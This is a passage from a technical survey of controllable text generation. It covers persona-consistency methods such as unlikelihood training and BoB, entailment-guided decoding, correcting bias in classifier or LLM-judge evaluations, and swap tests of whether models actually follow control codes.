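With the consistency reward alone, contradictions fell, but the replies became less fluent and more repetitive. Adding the naturalness reward fixed both problems and improved consistency a little further. The best system was still far less consistent than the people who played these personas. The evaluator judged that 48% of the human replies were entailed by the persona and 1.2% contradicted it.

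Song and colleagues also tested a similar generator that never received the persona. The same evaluator judged 8.4% of its replies to be entailed by the persona and 12.9% to contradict it. For a version with the persona in its input, the figures were 13.3% and 12.2%, so supplying the persona raised entailment by about five points but barely reduced contradictions. Compared with the generator without a persona, the system with both rewards was about eleven points higher on entailment and seven points lower on contradictions. The results without a persona show how often a reply fits the persona by chance, although this comparison is not a swap test.

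A separate evaluator meant that the generator did not score its own replies, but the evaluator was trained on the same Dialogue NLI pairs as the reward model, so the evaluator and reward model may share mistakes. Song and colleagues could not confirm the improvement in consistency through human evaluation, in which judges labelled most of the sampled replies neutral.

### Making contradictions unlikely

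A simpler approach is to train directly on sentences that the generator should not write. Li and colleagues did this with the contradictions in Dialogue NLI. For consistent pairs they kept the ordinary next-token loss, L⁺, which is CTRL's loss with the persona in place of the code. To contradictory pairs they applied an *unlikelihood loss*. For a persona P and a reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

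L⁻ = − Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ | P, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Suppose the persona is "I've a son" and the contradictory reply is "I have no kids". If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 after "I have", the loss for that token is −ln(1 − 0.9) = 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is only −ln(1 − 0.1) = 0.11. Training therefore penalizes the words the model is most likely to write more heavily. The loss covers every token of the contradictory reply, including harmless ones such as "I" and "have", but the consistent pairs help keep those words probable.

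Before this training, the model predicted contradictions more easily than neutral sentences. Its average perplexity was 12.5 on sentences that contradicted the premise (the first sentence of the pair) and 36.7 on neutral ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to shared words, since a contradiction often repeats most of the sentence it contradicts. After training, perplexity was 248.9 on contradictions and 9.1 on entailed sentences. On ordinary dialogue it barely changed, from 11.4 to 11.9.

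One of the paper's examples scores the sentence "I love running" after two different premises. Both say that the speaker loves baseball and basketball, but the first ends with "I do not like running though" and the second with "I do like running though". The model without unlikelihood training gave the sentence a perplexity of 25.5 after the first premise and 26.2 after the second, so changing the premise had almost no effect. The model with unlikelihood training gave it 226.9 and 3.1.

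The effect was much weaker with a full conversation as context. The perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5, while that of entailed sentences stayed at about 22. In both settings, Li and colleagues scored existing sentences and didn't measure how often the model's own replies contradicted the persona.

### BoB

Dialogue NLI still depends on annotated persona dialogues. BoB, short for "BERT over BERT", goes further and learns consistency from inference pairs that have nothing to do with dialogue. It has three parts, all of which start from BERT, a pre-trained language model that reads text in both directions:

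1. An encoder reads the persona and the other speaker's message.
2. A first decoder uses the encoder's output to draft a reply from left to right, as an ordinary generator does.
3. A second decoder reads the persona and the first decoder's hidden states for the whole draft, and produces the final reply.

The system trains on PersonaChat dialogues to reproduce human replies. Its second decoder also trains on MNLI, a large general collection of inference pairs, using the first sentence of each pair as the persona and the second as the reply. Training applies the likelihood loss L⁺ to entailed pairs and the unlikelihood loss L⁻ to contradictory pairs. The released code's readme, reproduced in the software catalogue entry Ecosyste.ms' *BoB*, lists no neutral pairs for training and lists Dialogue NLI only for evaluation.

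This division of labour makes sense if consistency can be judged without the other speaker's message, which is often the case. "I have no kids" conflicts with "I've a son" whatever the question was. But "No, never wanted any" contradicts that persona if the question was about children and is harmless if it was about tattoos. Inference pairs contain no question, so the second decoder can learn this difference only from the dialogues, through what the draft's hidden states retain of the message.

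### Consistency scores and delta perplexity

To measure consistency in generated replies, researchers often use the *consistency score*, which *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning* (2019) introduced. An inference model compares the reply with each persona sentence and the results are added up:

C(y) = Σⱼ NLI(y, pⱼ)

The NLI value is 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction, and a reply's score is the sum of its values across the persona's facts. With the persona "I've a son", "I work in a bank" and "I love jazz", the reply "My son visits me at the bank" scores 2 and "I have no kids" scores −1. A reply that entails one fact and contradicts another scores 0, the same as a neutral reply such as "How are you?"

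The score is still in use. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) applied it with inference models that were 84.1% accurate on English data and 82.3% accurate on Chinese. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) averaged it over all of a speaker's turns to rate whole dialogues.

Its main weakness is that it rewards replies for stating more persona facts, even when they are irrelevant. In reply to "How are you?", "I have a son, I work in a bank and I love jazz" scores 3, while "Fine, thanks" scores 0. *Generating Personalized Dialogue via Multi-Task Meta-Learning* (2021) describes how this can happen in training, where its method adds a second task of reconstructing the persona from the dialogue. With too much weight on that task, the model learns to include as much persona information as possible, and the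 replies become largely incoherent.

Song, Wang and colleagues also used *delta perplexity*, which needs no generated replies:

delta perplexity = perplexity of contradicted replies − perplexity of entailed replies

Delta perplexity measures how much harder it is for a model to predict contradictory replies than entailed ones. On PersonaChat, it was 76.1 for BoB and ranged from 4.0 to 12.6 for the baselines, which included CMAML, a system with little variety in its replies.

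Almost all of this advantage came from the unlikelihood loss. Without it, delta perplexity fell by 90%, from 76.1 to 7.8, which put BoB among the baselines. But human ratings of consistency fell by only 20%, from 0.60 to 0.48. *BoB* suggests that the versions with parts removed may be copying words from the persona. A reply that repeats "I've a son" looks consistent even if the model can't infer that a person with a son has a child.

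Song, Wang and colleagues also tested BoB on a Chinese collection of everyday dialogues. In a random sample, only 1% of the replies concerned the speaker's persona, and no system was consistently the best. This is unsurprising, since such conversations rarely call for persona control. A score averaged over everyday chat would therefore be a poor measure of it.

### Whether the replies depend on the persona

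Delta perplexity is close to what BoB's training optimises, because the unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of contradictory sentences and delta perplexity measures how improbable they have become. The result still shows that the training transfers across domains, since the training pairs came from MNLI and the test pairs from dialogue. That transfer was not guaranteed, given how badly the model trained on image captions did on Dialogue NLI. But a model can assign low probability to contradictions written by others and still generate different ones.

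Delta perplexity can also be large when training hardly changes the output. For example, a contradictory reply of four tokens, three with a probability of 0.2 and one with 0.01, has a perplexity of (5 × 5 × 5 × 100)^(1/4), or about 10.6. If training reduces the last probability to 0.0001, the perplexity rises to 33.4. The measure more than triples, but the generator's replies stay almost the same because it would have written that token only once in a hundred times before training.

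A swap test with two conflicting personas would directly check whether the model's responses follow the persona, but *BoB* reports no such test. A model that merely copies from the persona would pass an easy version. For example, when asked about children, it could repeat "I've a son" under one persona and "I've never had children" under the other. Questions whose correct answers share no words with the persona would be more informative.

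BoB's perplexities are also hard to interpret because its second decoder may have access to the tokens it has to predict. To compute perplexity, a program feeds the model a fixed reply and records the probability of each token. An ordinary decoder predicts each token from the earlier tokens only. BoB's second decoder reads the first decoder's hidden states for the whole reply. The states for later positions carry information about the tokens before them, so they can reveal the token being predicted. The equations in *BoB* suggest this leak but don't prove it, since the code could mask those positions.

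The published figures fit this suspicion. The readme at Ecosyste.ms gives a test perplexity of 21.037 for the first decoder and 7.813 for the second. The encoder has already supplied the persona to the first decoder, so the second has no new source of information about the reply, and extra processing alone seems unlikely to cut perplexity by almost two thirds. If there is a leak, BoB's perplexity isn't comparable with that of an ordinary generator, and its delta perplexity would show only that the second decoder can recognise a contradiction already in its input. That ability could still help during generation if the draft contradicts the persona, but confirming this would require checking the generated replies.

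The readme includes one generated example, in which the persona works for the US postal service, has a German shepherd and is terrified of scorpions. The first decoder's reply was "that's cool. i'm a train driver." The second decoder's version was "i'm a bit of a canadian who works for america." This more or less removes the contradiction, but the new reply is vague and adds an unsupported nationality. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it does show why a perplexity of 7.8 is weak evidence of the replies' quality.

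### Entailment scores during decoding

More recent methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and use an inference model to guide decoding. This is weighted decoding with a new kind of classifier, whose output depends on a particular source text. Inference models are trained on complete sentences, but a decoder has to choose the next token of an unfinished one. Earlier methods handled this by completing the text for every candidate token and scoring the result, which is slow and can penalise a good token for a mistake in the generated continuation.

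Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to judge directly whether a source entails an unfinished text. They count a prefix as entailed if the source entails some sensible completion of it. To make training data, they located the first unsupported phrase in each faulty summary, then labeled prefixes that stop before this phrase as entailed and prefixes that include all of it as not entailed. In one example, a summary has reached "Former goalkeeper" and the generator ranks "Jeremy" as the most likely next word, but the article supports "Nicky". The inference model can flag "Jeremy" before the generator continues the sentence.

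If the inference model gives a candidate token an entailment probability q below 0.5, the program changes the token's logit z to

z + λ · log(q / (1 − q))

With λ = 1 and q = 0.2, the added term is ln(0.25) = −1.39, which cuts the token's weight to a quarter before normalization. Tokens with q of 0.5 or more keep their logits, so the control only discourages unsupported words and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

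Harary and colleagues tested this on two collections of news articles, XSum and CNN/DM. They measured faithfulness as the share of summary sentences that another, larger inference model judged to follow from the article:

| Generator | XSum, plain | XSum, controlled | CNN/DM, plain | CNN/DM, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 66.7% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 76.2% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% |
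| Llama, 8 billion | 81.5% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 90.8% |

The controlled 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the plain 8-billion-parameter model on XSum but not on CNN/DM, and GPT-4.1 rated it a little below the larger model on both. Fluency scores hardly changed. Control raised the 3-billion-parameter model's time per XSum summary from 3.1 to 5.4 seconds. With the smallest generator, a summary took 4.8 seconds, compared with 114 seconds for the method that completes the text for every candidate.

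The gains came even though the inference model is far from reliable on short prefixes. Harary and colleagues measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its error flags that were correct with the share of errors it caught. On summaries with human-marked errors, the model scored 47.6 out of 100, compared with 33.3 for the best existing model of similar size. It scored only 27.0 in roughly the first third of a sentence.

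PrefixNLI would need to be modified for persona dialogue. It separates entailed text from everything else, which suits summaries because every statement in a summary should have support in the article. But about half of the human replies in PersonaChat were neutral towards the persona, so penalizing everything the persona doesn't entail would discourage neutral replies like "How are you?" as well as contradictions like "I have no kids". The penalty should therefore apply only to contradictions, as it did in Welleck and colleagues' re-ranking.

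Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, explain why a steering vector is a poor fit for entailment. Positive sentiment is the same property in every text, so a developer can compute one direction and reuse it. But a summary that follows from one conversation can be false of another, so no single direction represents "agrees with whatever the source says". The same reasoning applies to a system that has to follow any persona a user supplies, although a fixed trait such as cheerfulness could still have its own vector.

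Their method works on masked diffusion models. These start with a row of blanks, predict all the missing tokens at once, make some of the predictions permanent and repeat. Normally, the model fixes the tokens it is most confident about. Aigueperse and colleagues also measure how much the entailment score of the provisional text drops when they delete each token, and rank the tokens by

λ · confidence + (1 − λ) · contribution to entailment

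with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.75, a token with confidence 0.9 and contribution 0.2 scores 0.725. One with confidence 0.8 and contribution 1 scores 0.85, so the model fixes it first even though it is less sure of it.

In a test on summarising 300 dialogues, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raised the average entailment probability from 0.31 to 0.54 for LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.34 to 0.60 for Dream-7B. Perplexity also rose from about 22 to about 27 for both models. The number of generation steps stayed the same, so the gain did not come from extra rounds of refinement. However, the scoring made generation 49% slower in a benchmark with sentiment as the target.

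The method optimises an entailment score directly, so a rise in that score could reflect only the quirks of the inference model behind it. Aigueperse and colleagues therefore scored the same summaries with an independent entailment model, and the settings ranked in the same order. Both models could still overrate vague summaries, because a summary that leaves out most of the conversation is easy to entail and an entailment score doesn't penalise omissions.

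## Scoring whether the attribute is present

Measuring control accuracy and sensitivity requires judging whether each output has the attribute. A sentiment classifier can make a good controller look mediocre if it misses a quarter of positive texts, or a poor one look excellent if it shares the controller's errors. Researchers can detect both problems and correct the scores with a modest number of human labels.

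### Choosing an evaluator

A rule is the best evaluator for attributes that a program can count or match, such as length or a banned word. It takes almost no compute, and anyone can check it. It is less accurate when the attribute can take many forms. *Genesis Steering* (2026), a study of steering vectors, compared a rule with a language-model judge on 28,400 replies to harmless requests. The rule, which searched for explicit refusal phrases such as "I cannot help", labeled 34.4% of replies as refusals, while the judge labeled 46.3%. Their labels matched on 85.2% of replies, so about 13% were labeled refusals only by the judge and about 1.5% only by the rule. Many of the 13% are probably refusals in other words, but comparing two automatic evaluators can't show which one was right.

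A trained classifier can recognise attributes that no word list captures, and it can score thousands of texts with little compute. However, it has to pick one of its labels even for gibberish. *The Illusion of Control* (2026), which tested control over restaurant reviews, found that its benchmark's official classifier tended to give badly degraded text a default label. If that label is "positive", a method that produces such text can be marked correct whenever a positive review is requested. *The Illusion of Control* therefore added a language-model judge, which assessed 20 outputs from one failing method. Nine were word salad and eleven were off-topic fragments, such as city news.

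Most classifiers produce a probability, and the cutoff that turns it into a yes or no affects how often the attribute is counted as present. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, counted appeals to values such as security and achievement in 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Their classifier found 39% fewer mentions than expert annotators did when the cutoff was the default 0.5, and 28% more than the annotators when it was the one that gave the best classification score.

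A language-model judge needs only a written description of the attribute, so it can score a persona or an unusual style that has no labelled examples. People remain the standard for attributes such as gloominess that depend on how a text strikes a reader, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people agreed with one another on 91.6% of labels for genre, tone and other properties of 100 stories, and the language-model judge agreed with them on 89.9%.

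### How reliable language-model judges are

Recent steering studies mostly report good agreement between LLM judges and people. A Llama-3.3-70B judge in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) was 94% accurate against human labels. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* had three people check 600 outputs that GPT-5-nano had labelled as steered too little, successfully or too much. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared ratings from GPT-4o-mini with those of one person on 50 outputs and found a correlation of about 0.70.

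Overall agreement between a judge model and people can be high even when the judge is unreliable on one label. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) had people check Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts on 100 outputs from steered diffusion models. They agreed with 99% of its verdicts on sentiment, 97% on topic and 89% on formality. But they accepted only 55% of its "informal" verdicts, compared with 99% of its "formal" ones, and the study steered two of its four models towards informality. The annotators also saw the judge's verdict when they were asked whether they agreed with it, which may have inflated agreement.

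Kappa can be near zero despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose two annotators each reject one of the judge's 100 verdicts, but not the same one. They agree on 98% of the outputs, while the agreement expected by chance is 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about −0.01, which is the value Zhou and colleagues report for sentiment.

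A judge's accuracy is more informative when reported separately for outputs with and without the attribute. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a judge checked 191 outputs for the effects of steering. It detected 98% of the effects that a person had found, and 90% of its positive verdicts were correct. Together with its overall accuracy of 92%, these figures imply that it reported an effect in roughly 18% of the outputs where the person found none.

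### Evaluators that share the controller's data

A controller built around a classifier pushes the text towards whatever that classifier scores highly, even when the score is wrong. An evaluator trained on the same data may make the same errors and count them as successes. This risk applies to the toxicity classifier that partly detects bad grammar and to the persona evaluator trained on Dialogue NLI.

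*Mix and Match* (2022) reports accuracy on both the classifier that guides its sampling and external classifiers. High accuracy on the guiding classifier is expected, because the method samples text according to that classifier's scores. If accuracy is much lower on the external classifiers, much of the apparent control may be specific to the guiding classifier.

The overlap between steering and scoring can be less obvious. For two of their models, Zhou and colleagues used a formality classifier to choose the reviews from which they computed the steering direction, then scored the outputs with the same classifier. They argue that this isn't directly circular because the reviews and the outputs are different texts. Using different texts rules out memorisation, but a classifier that wrongly scores long words as formal would make that error on both. For the other two models, they computed the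 direction from a collection labelled by people, but the classifier had been trained partly on that collection.

The classifier ranked settings in much the same order as the language-model judge, which is some reason to trust it. Across 4,560 combinations of model, method and strength, the rank correlation between the classifier's confidence and the judge's verdicts was 0.83 for style, compared with 0.92 for topic. This agreement is only weak evidence that the classifier got the size of the effect right.

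To keep the controller and evaluator independent, a developer should build them from different sources of auxiliary data, such as film reviews for the controller and product reviews for the evaluator. Splitting one collection at random leaves the same quirks in both halves. A judge model should come from a different family than the one that wrote or labelled the auxiliary data. *MetaSteer* warns that steering studies often use the same model to generate text and to judge it.

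If a language model labelled the auxiliary data, the developer can also repeat the labelling with another model. *Steer2Edit* (2026) did this for 408 answers labelled as truthful or not, and the two models agreed on 83.8%. Rebuilding the controller with the second set of labels raised accuracy on a truthfulness test from 40.3% to 50.6%, while the first set had raised it to 53.1%. The improvement did not depend on one labeller, but two models can make the same mistake, so people should still label some of the final outputs.

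### An attempt to do without a trained classifier

Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *CTRLEval*, tried to avoid training an evaluator on labelled text at all. They used PEGASUS, a language model that had learned to fill gaps in text, and turned the attribute into a gap. For sentiment, the program adds "It was ___." to the output and computes

score = P("good") / [P("good") + P("bad")]

Because the result depends on the wording, CTRLEval averages it over 72 combinations of wording and label words for sentiment and 32 for topic. It gives more weight to combinations whose label words have a higher probability under the model.

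Ke and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,320 texts from CTRL, PPLM, GeDi and one other system. The correlation between CTRLEval's score and the ratings was 0.29 for sentiment and 0.52 for topic, so a straight-line fit would explain about 8% and 27% of the variation in ratings. Both shares are too low for judging individual texts, and the sentiment score is of limited use even for averages.

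A trained topic classifier was 91.5% accurate on test data from its own news collection, but its scores for generated text had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with human ratings, compared with 0.40 for CTRLEval. Accuracy and correlation are different measures, but high accuracy on familiar data did not guarantee that the classifier would agree with human ratings of generated text.

### Why counting verdicts gives the wrong share

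Counting an evaluator's verdicts usually gives a biased estimate of the share of outputs that have the attribute, even if the evaluator is independent. In *Do NOT Classify and Count*, Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026) asked three generators for 10,000 very short stories each, specifying a title and a positive, neutral or negative sentiment for each story. Two researchers independently labelled 100 stories from each generator, agreed on 257 of the 300, and settled the rest by discussion.

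Three classifiers then judged all the stories: a small trained sentiment classifier, a prompted Llama-3.2-3B, and GPT-5, which was OpenAI's latest model at the time. The table gives the share of stories that each evaluator judged to have the requested sentiment:

| Generator | People (100 stories) | Small classifier | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 60.9% | 72.0% | 79.7% |
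| Llama-2-7B | 80% | 63.5% | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 59.9% | 70.5% | 74.6% |

All nine classifier figures are lower than the human ones, and the small classifier even ranks Llama-2-7B above the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

The bias follows from two error rates. The true positive rate, tpr, is the share of successful outputs that the evaluator accepts. The false positive rate, fpr, is the share of failed outputs that it accepts. If the true success rate is p, the expected measured rate is

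measured rate = tpr · p + fpr · (1 − p)

With tpr = 0.9, fpr = 0.1 and p = 0.3, this gives 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. In every 100 outputs, the evaluator misses 3 successes but accepts 7 failures, so the measured rate is four percentage points too high. At p = 0.8 it would be six points too low. The two kinds of error cancel out only at p = 0.5.

In the story experiment, the classifiers often labeled successful stories as failures, but rarely the reverse. GPT-5 labeled as successful 70 of the 80 Llama-2-7B stories that people judged successful, and 1 of 18 that people judged failures (the published counts omit two of the 20 failures). At these rates, GPT-5 would understate any true success rate above about 31%.

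*A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) shows that labeling more items with a classifier doesn't reduce the bias of the resulting estimate. For Llama-2-7B, 10,000 verdicts gave each classifier's figure a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point, yet the figures were up to 16 points below the human estimate.

### How to correct the count

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for p:

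p = (measured rate − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

In the example, (0.34 − 0.1) / 0.8 gives back 0.3. In practice, the error rates have to be estimated from human labels, and errors in those estimates carry over to the result. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when this correction is more precise than ignoring the judge and using the same human labels to estimate p directly. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, the correction is more precise only when the judge is right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where p is 0.5. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes between chatbot answers was accurate enough.

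Saaro and colleagues' Bayesian method avoids that choice because it also uses the human labels as direct evidence about p. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-5, it works like this:

1. People judged 80 of the 100 stories successful. This gives a range of plausible values for p, described by the distribution Beta(81, 21), which is centred near 0.8.
2. GPT-5 accepted 70 of those 80 successes and rejected 10, so tpr gets the distribution Beta(71, 11). It accepted 1 failure and rejected 17, so fpr gets Beta(2, 18).
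3. GPT-5's count on the 9,900 unlabelled stories shows which combinations of p, tpr and fpr are plausible. For example, p = 0.8 with tpr = 0.7 is unlikely, because it would require an fpr of more than 0.9 to produce the observed rate of about 74%.
4. A program draws many combinations that fit both the human labels and the count. The average value of p in these draws is the corrected success rate, and their spread is its uncertainty.

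For Llama-2-7B, the published results correspond to corrected rates of about 83% with the small classifier, 80% with Llama-3.2-3B and 81% with GPT-5, compared with raw counts of 63.5% to 74.3%. The correction also fixed the ranking. Based on the human labels alone, the probability that Llama-3.3-70B was better than Llama-2-7B was 0.85. Based on the small classifier's raw count, it was 0.00, and the correction raised it to 0.74.

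The gain in precision was modest. For Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation fell from about 4 percentage points with the human labels alone to just under 3 with any of the classifiers. GPT-5's 9,900 verdicts improved precision about as much as 91 additional human labels would have. In a simulation with 500 human labels, the verdicts were equivalent to about 480 additional labels, because the error rates were then known more precisely.

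Saaro and colleagues recommend repeating the correction for each generator because an evaluator's error rates depend on the text it evaluates. Their stories are weak evidence for this, since GPT-5 accepted between 86% and 88% of the successes from each of the three generators, a difference that could easily be chance. A parallel experiment with images is more convincing. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and an object detector accepted 10 of 39 failed images from one generator but only 1 of 95 from another. Applying the first generator's error rates to the second would have given a badly wrong answer.

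### What evaluator errors do to sensitivity

Saaro and colleagues' rates combine positive, neutral and negative requests, but sensitivity compares outputs under different signals. The error rates should therefore refer to the attribute itself, such as "this text is positive", whatever the request was. Let p₁ be the true share of positive texts when the signal asks for them and p₀ the share when it asks for the opposite. If the evaluator has the same error rates under both signals, then

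measured sensitivity = [tpr · p₁ + fpr · (1 − p₁)] − [tpr · p₀ + fpr · (1 − p₀)] = (tpr − fpr) · (p₁ − p₀)

With a true positive rate (tpr) of 0.9 and a false positive rate (fpr) of 0.1, a true sensitivity of 0.50 appears as 0.40. The judge in *Many Are My Names*, with a tpr of about 0.98 and an fpr of about 0.18, would shrink it by the same factor. This kind of error makes control look weaker than it is, but as long as tpr is greater than fpr, it can't create an effect where there is none or reverse the direction of a real one.

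If the evaluator's error rates differ between control signals, it can report an effect that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Suppose 30% of texts are positive under either signal, so the true sensitivity is zero, and tpr is 0.9 for both. If fpr is 0.1 when the signal asks for negative text but 0.3 when it asks for positive text, the measured shares are 0.34 and 0.48, which gives a false sensitivity of 0.14. Now suppose the controller raises the true share from 30% to 50% but makes the text so odd that tpr drops from 0.9 to 0.58, while fpr stays at 0.1. Both measured shares are then 0.34, and the real effect is hidden.

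*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found a case of this kind when steering a small Gemma model towards "evil". As strength increased, the judge soon labelled more outputs as evil, but many of them merely contained words such as "cold" or "sad". The judge's prompt allowed any word linked to the concept to count, so false positives increased before the attribute did. A stricter prompt, with examples of sad or gloomy text that should not count, removed most of the false rise.

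Yeste and Rosso's comparison of manifestos and news shows that a correction can make an estimate worse if it ignores differences in error rates between groups. For concern about equality and justice, the experts found a difference of 10.2 percentage points between the two kinds of text. Among sentences without that value, the classifier wrongly flagged 8.1% from manifestos and 2.8% from news. Correcting both groups with the same pooled error rates produced an estimated difference of 30.4 points. A prompted Gemma-2-9B detected another value, excitement and novelty, more often in news than in manifestos, while the experts found the opposite.

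### How many outputs to label

For a test with two signals, 100 human labels per signal for each generator is a reasonable starting point. The labeled outputs should be a random sample of those being scored, with the same contexts under both signals. The labeler should see neither the requested attribute nor the evaluator's verdict. A second person should label at least some of the same outputs to measure how much people agree.

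The correction can then be a simple addition, done separately for each signal:

corrected share = evaluator's share on all outputs + (human share − evaluator's share on the labelled outputs)

If the evaluator rates 70% of all texts positive, but rates 69% of the labelled sample positive where people rate 74%, the average error is 5 points. Adding it gives a corrected share of 75%. Yeste and Rosso got much better results with this correction than by estimating true and false positive rates separately for each group. The separate rates were so noisy that the figures corrected with them revealed none of the nine clear differences between manifestos and news.

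The number of labels needed depends mainly on d, the share of outputs on which the evaluator and people disagree. With B labels per signal and many more unlabelled outputs, the 95% margin of error on sensitivity is roughly

±1.96 · √(2d / B)

For d = 0.1, 100 labels per signal give a margin of about ±0.09, and 300 give about ±0.05. For d = 0.2, 100 labels give ±0.12, no better than using the human labels alone when the true shares are 75% and 25%. It is then simpler to report the human result or find a better evaluator.

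Labelling only the outputs that look doubtful would base the correction on an unusually difficult sample, which random sampling avoids. A random sample is also close to the most efficient mix for estimating error rates. When the evaluator marks 34% of outputs as positive and makes both kinds of error equally often, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a mix of about twice as many labelled outputs without the attribute as with it, which is roughly what random sampling provides.

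Changing the generator or rewording the judge prompt requires new labels. So does a large change in control strength, as the "evil" example shows. If the budget doesn't cover labels at every strength, it is best to label outputs with no control and outputs at the strength the developer intends to use.

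## Changing the signal and keeping the context

A swap test changes the signal and keeps the context fixed, so any difference in how often the attribute appears comes from the signal, apart from random variation. For a signal with two values, the test requires about twice as many outputs as an ordinary evaluation but no new training.

### How to run a swap test

1. Choose contexts that resemble the system's intended inputs and leave room for every value of the attribute. For each context, record which value it suggests. A text that somebody has already written for that context shows this. Otherwise, a classifier that reads only the context can predict it.
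2. Generate from every context under every signal, and once with no signal.
3. Keep the decoding settings the same throughout, including the sampling temperature, the length limit and any step that ranks or discards candidates.
4. Score the outputs with an evaluator that has no information about which signal produced them.
5. Separate *agreeing requests*, where the signal asks for the value that the context suggests, from *opposing requests*, and report a success rate for each.
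6. Reword the signal without changing its meaning and generate again, to find out how much the output varies anyway.

Outputs from the same context are not independent, so the sample size is the number of contexts. Computing the difference between signals for each context and then resampling whole contexts gives a margin of error. With 200 contexts, one output per signal and a sensitivity of about 0.5, the 95% margin is roughly ±0.08, not counting evaluator errors.

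### Why a random test split hides the problem

Chai and colleagues' experiments with news headlines at Microsoft are the clearest example of what a swap test can reveal. They used PENS, a collection of news articles with headlines, and a code for "short" or "long" headlines, divided at 55 characters. A classifier that read only the article predicted the length class of its headline with 73% accuracy on new articles. Always guessing "long", the more common class, would have given 64% accuracy.

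Article length explains little of this, since its correlation with the headline's length class was only 0.1. Individual words also predicted the class, with "saildrone" and "petfinder" indicating a short headline and the names of big outlets, such as "usa today", indicating a long one.

The usual evaluation splits such a collection at random into training and test articles and sets the code for each test article to match its real headline, so an article with a long headline gets the code "long". The random split preserves the correlation between article and length, so a model that ignored the code and chose the length from the article alone could score about 73%.

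Chai and colleagues trained BART-base, a small language model, with the length codes, and then generated a headline for every test article with each of the two codes. The headline had the requested length in 89.6% of cases when the code matched the real headline's length, but in only 64.1% when it didn't. The usual evaluation uses only matching codes, so it would have measured only the 89.6%.

### Calculating the effect of the code

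These two success rates are enough to calculate sensitivity. Take an article whose real headline was long. Success on the agreeing request means a long headline under the code "long". Success on the opposing request means a short headline under the code "short", so the share of long headlines under that code is 1 − 0.641. The difference is

sensitivity = 0.896 − (1 − 0.641) = 0.896 + 0.641 − 1 = 0.537

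The same calculation works for articles with short headlines if the two lengths are swapped, so the formula holds for the average over all articles. Switching the code therefore changed the share of long headlines by about 54 percentage points.

Subtracting the success rates instead gives 0.896 − 0.641 = 0.255, which is roughly how much the kind of article changes the outcome when the code stays fixed. The code therefore had about twice the influence of the article. The two rates also imply that between 53.7% and 64.1% of articles received a correct headline under both codes. For more than a third of the articles, at least one of the two headlines had the wrong length.

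Chai and colleagues ran the same test on two other tasks, each with nine codes. In the first, the model wrote the next sentence of a meta-review, a conference chair's summary of the reviews of a submitted paper. The code gave the sentence's purpose, such as "strength", "weakness" or "decision". In the second, the model wrote a search advertisement for a web page, and the code gave the selling point, such as price or location. The success rate for meta-reviews was 90% on agreeing requests and 75% on opposing ones. For advertisements, it was 76% on agreeing requests and 65% on opposing ones.

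With K codes, a wrong output can belong to any of the other K − 1 categories, so the two-code formula no longer applies. A model that ignores the code produces the same category under every request, and succeeds on exactly one of the K. If every output belongs to one of the categories, the average sensitivity is therefore

(agreeing + (K − 1) · opposing − 1) / (K − 1)

This gives about 0.74 for meta-reviews and 0.62 for advertisements. For K = 2, it reduces to the calculation for headlines. The headline and meta-review models had almost the same success rate on agreeing requests, but the headline model was much less sensitive to its code.

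### Why the model learns the attribute from the context

The headline model relied on the article for length even though the code was always correct in training, because a rule set the code from the real headline. This can happen because, as with CTRL, a code adds little in training where the context already predicts the text, and an article often suggests the usual headline length for its kind of story. The training data also contains few examples of unusual combinations, such as a short headline on a subject that normally gets a long one.

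Chai and colleagues describe this in causal terms. The share of long headlines among articles like x differs from the overall share, or p(a | x) ≠ p(a), where a is the attribute. The article is therefore a confounder, connected to both the supposed cause (the code) and the outcome (the headline). They tried two ways of changing the training data to bring p(a | x) closer to p(a).

*Inverse propensity resampling* makes unusual combinations more common. A classifier estimates each example's propensity, the probability of its actual attribute given the context. The program then draws a new training set with replacement, weighting each example by 1 divided by its propensity. Suppose 100 similar articles have 80 long headlines and 20 short ones. Each long headline gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each short one gets 1/0.2 = 5, so each group has a total weight of 100.

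FAST, which stands for feedback-aware self-training, creates the missing combinations instead:

1. Train a model with control codes in the ordinary way.
2. For each training context, generate an output under every code except the one that matches the real text.
3. Check each output with a rule or classifier, and discard it if it lacks the requested attribute.
4. Add the remaining outputs to the original data and train again.

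The check matters because the model in step 2 already has the weakness the method is meant to fix. The check removed 38% of the generated headlines, 25% of the meta-review sentences and 40% of the advertisements. Without the check, accuracy was 7 to 12 percentage points lower. On headlines it fell to 73%, below the ordinary model's 78%.

### How well the repairs worked

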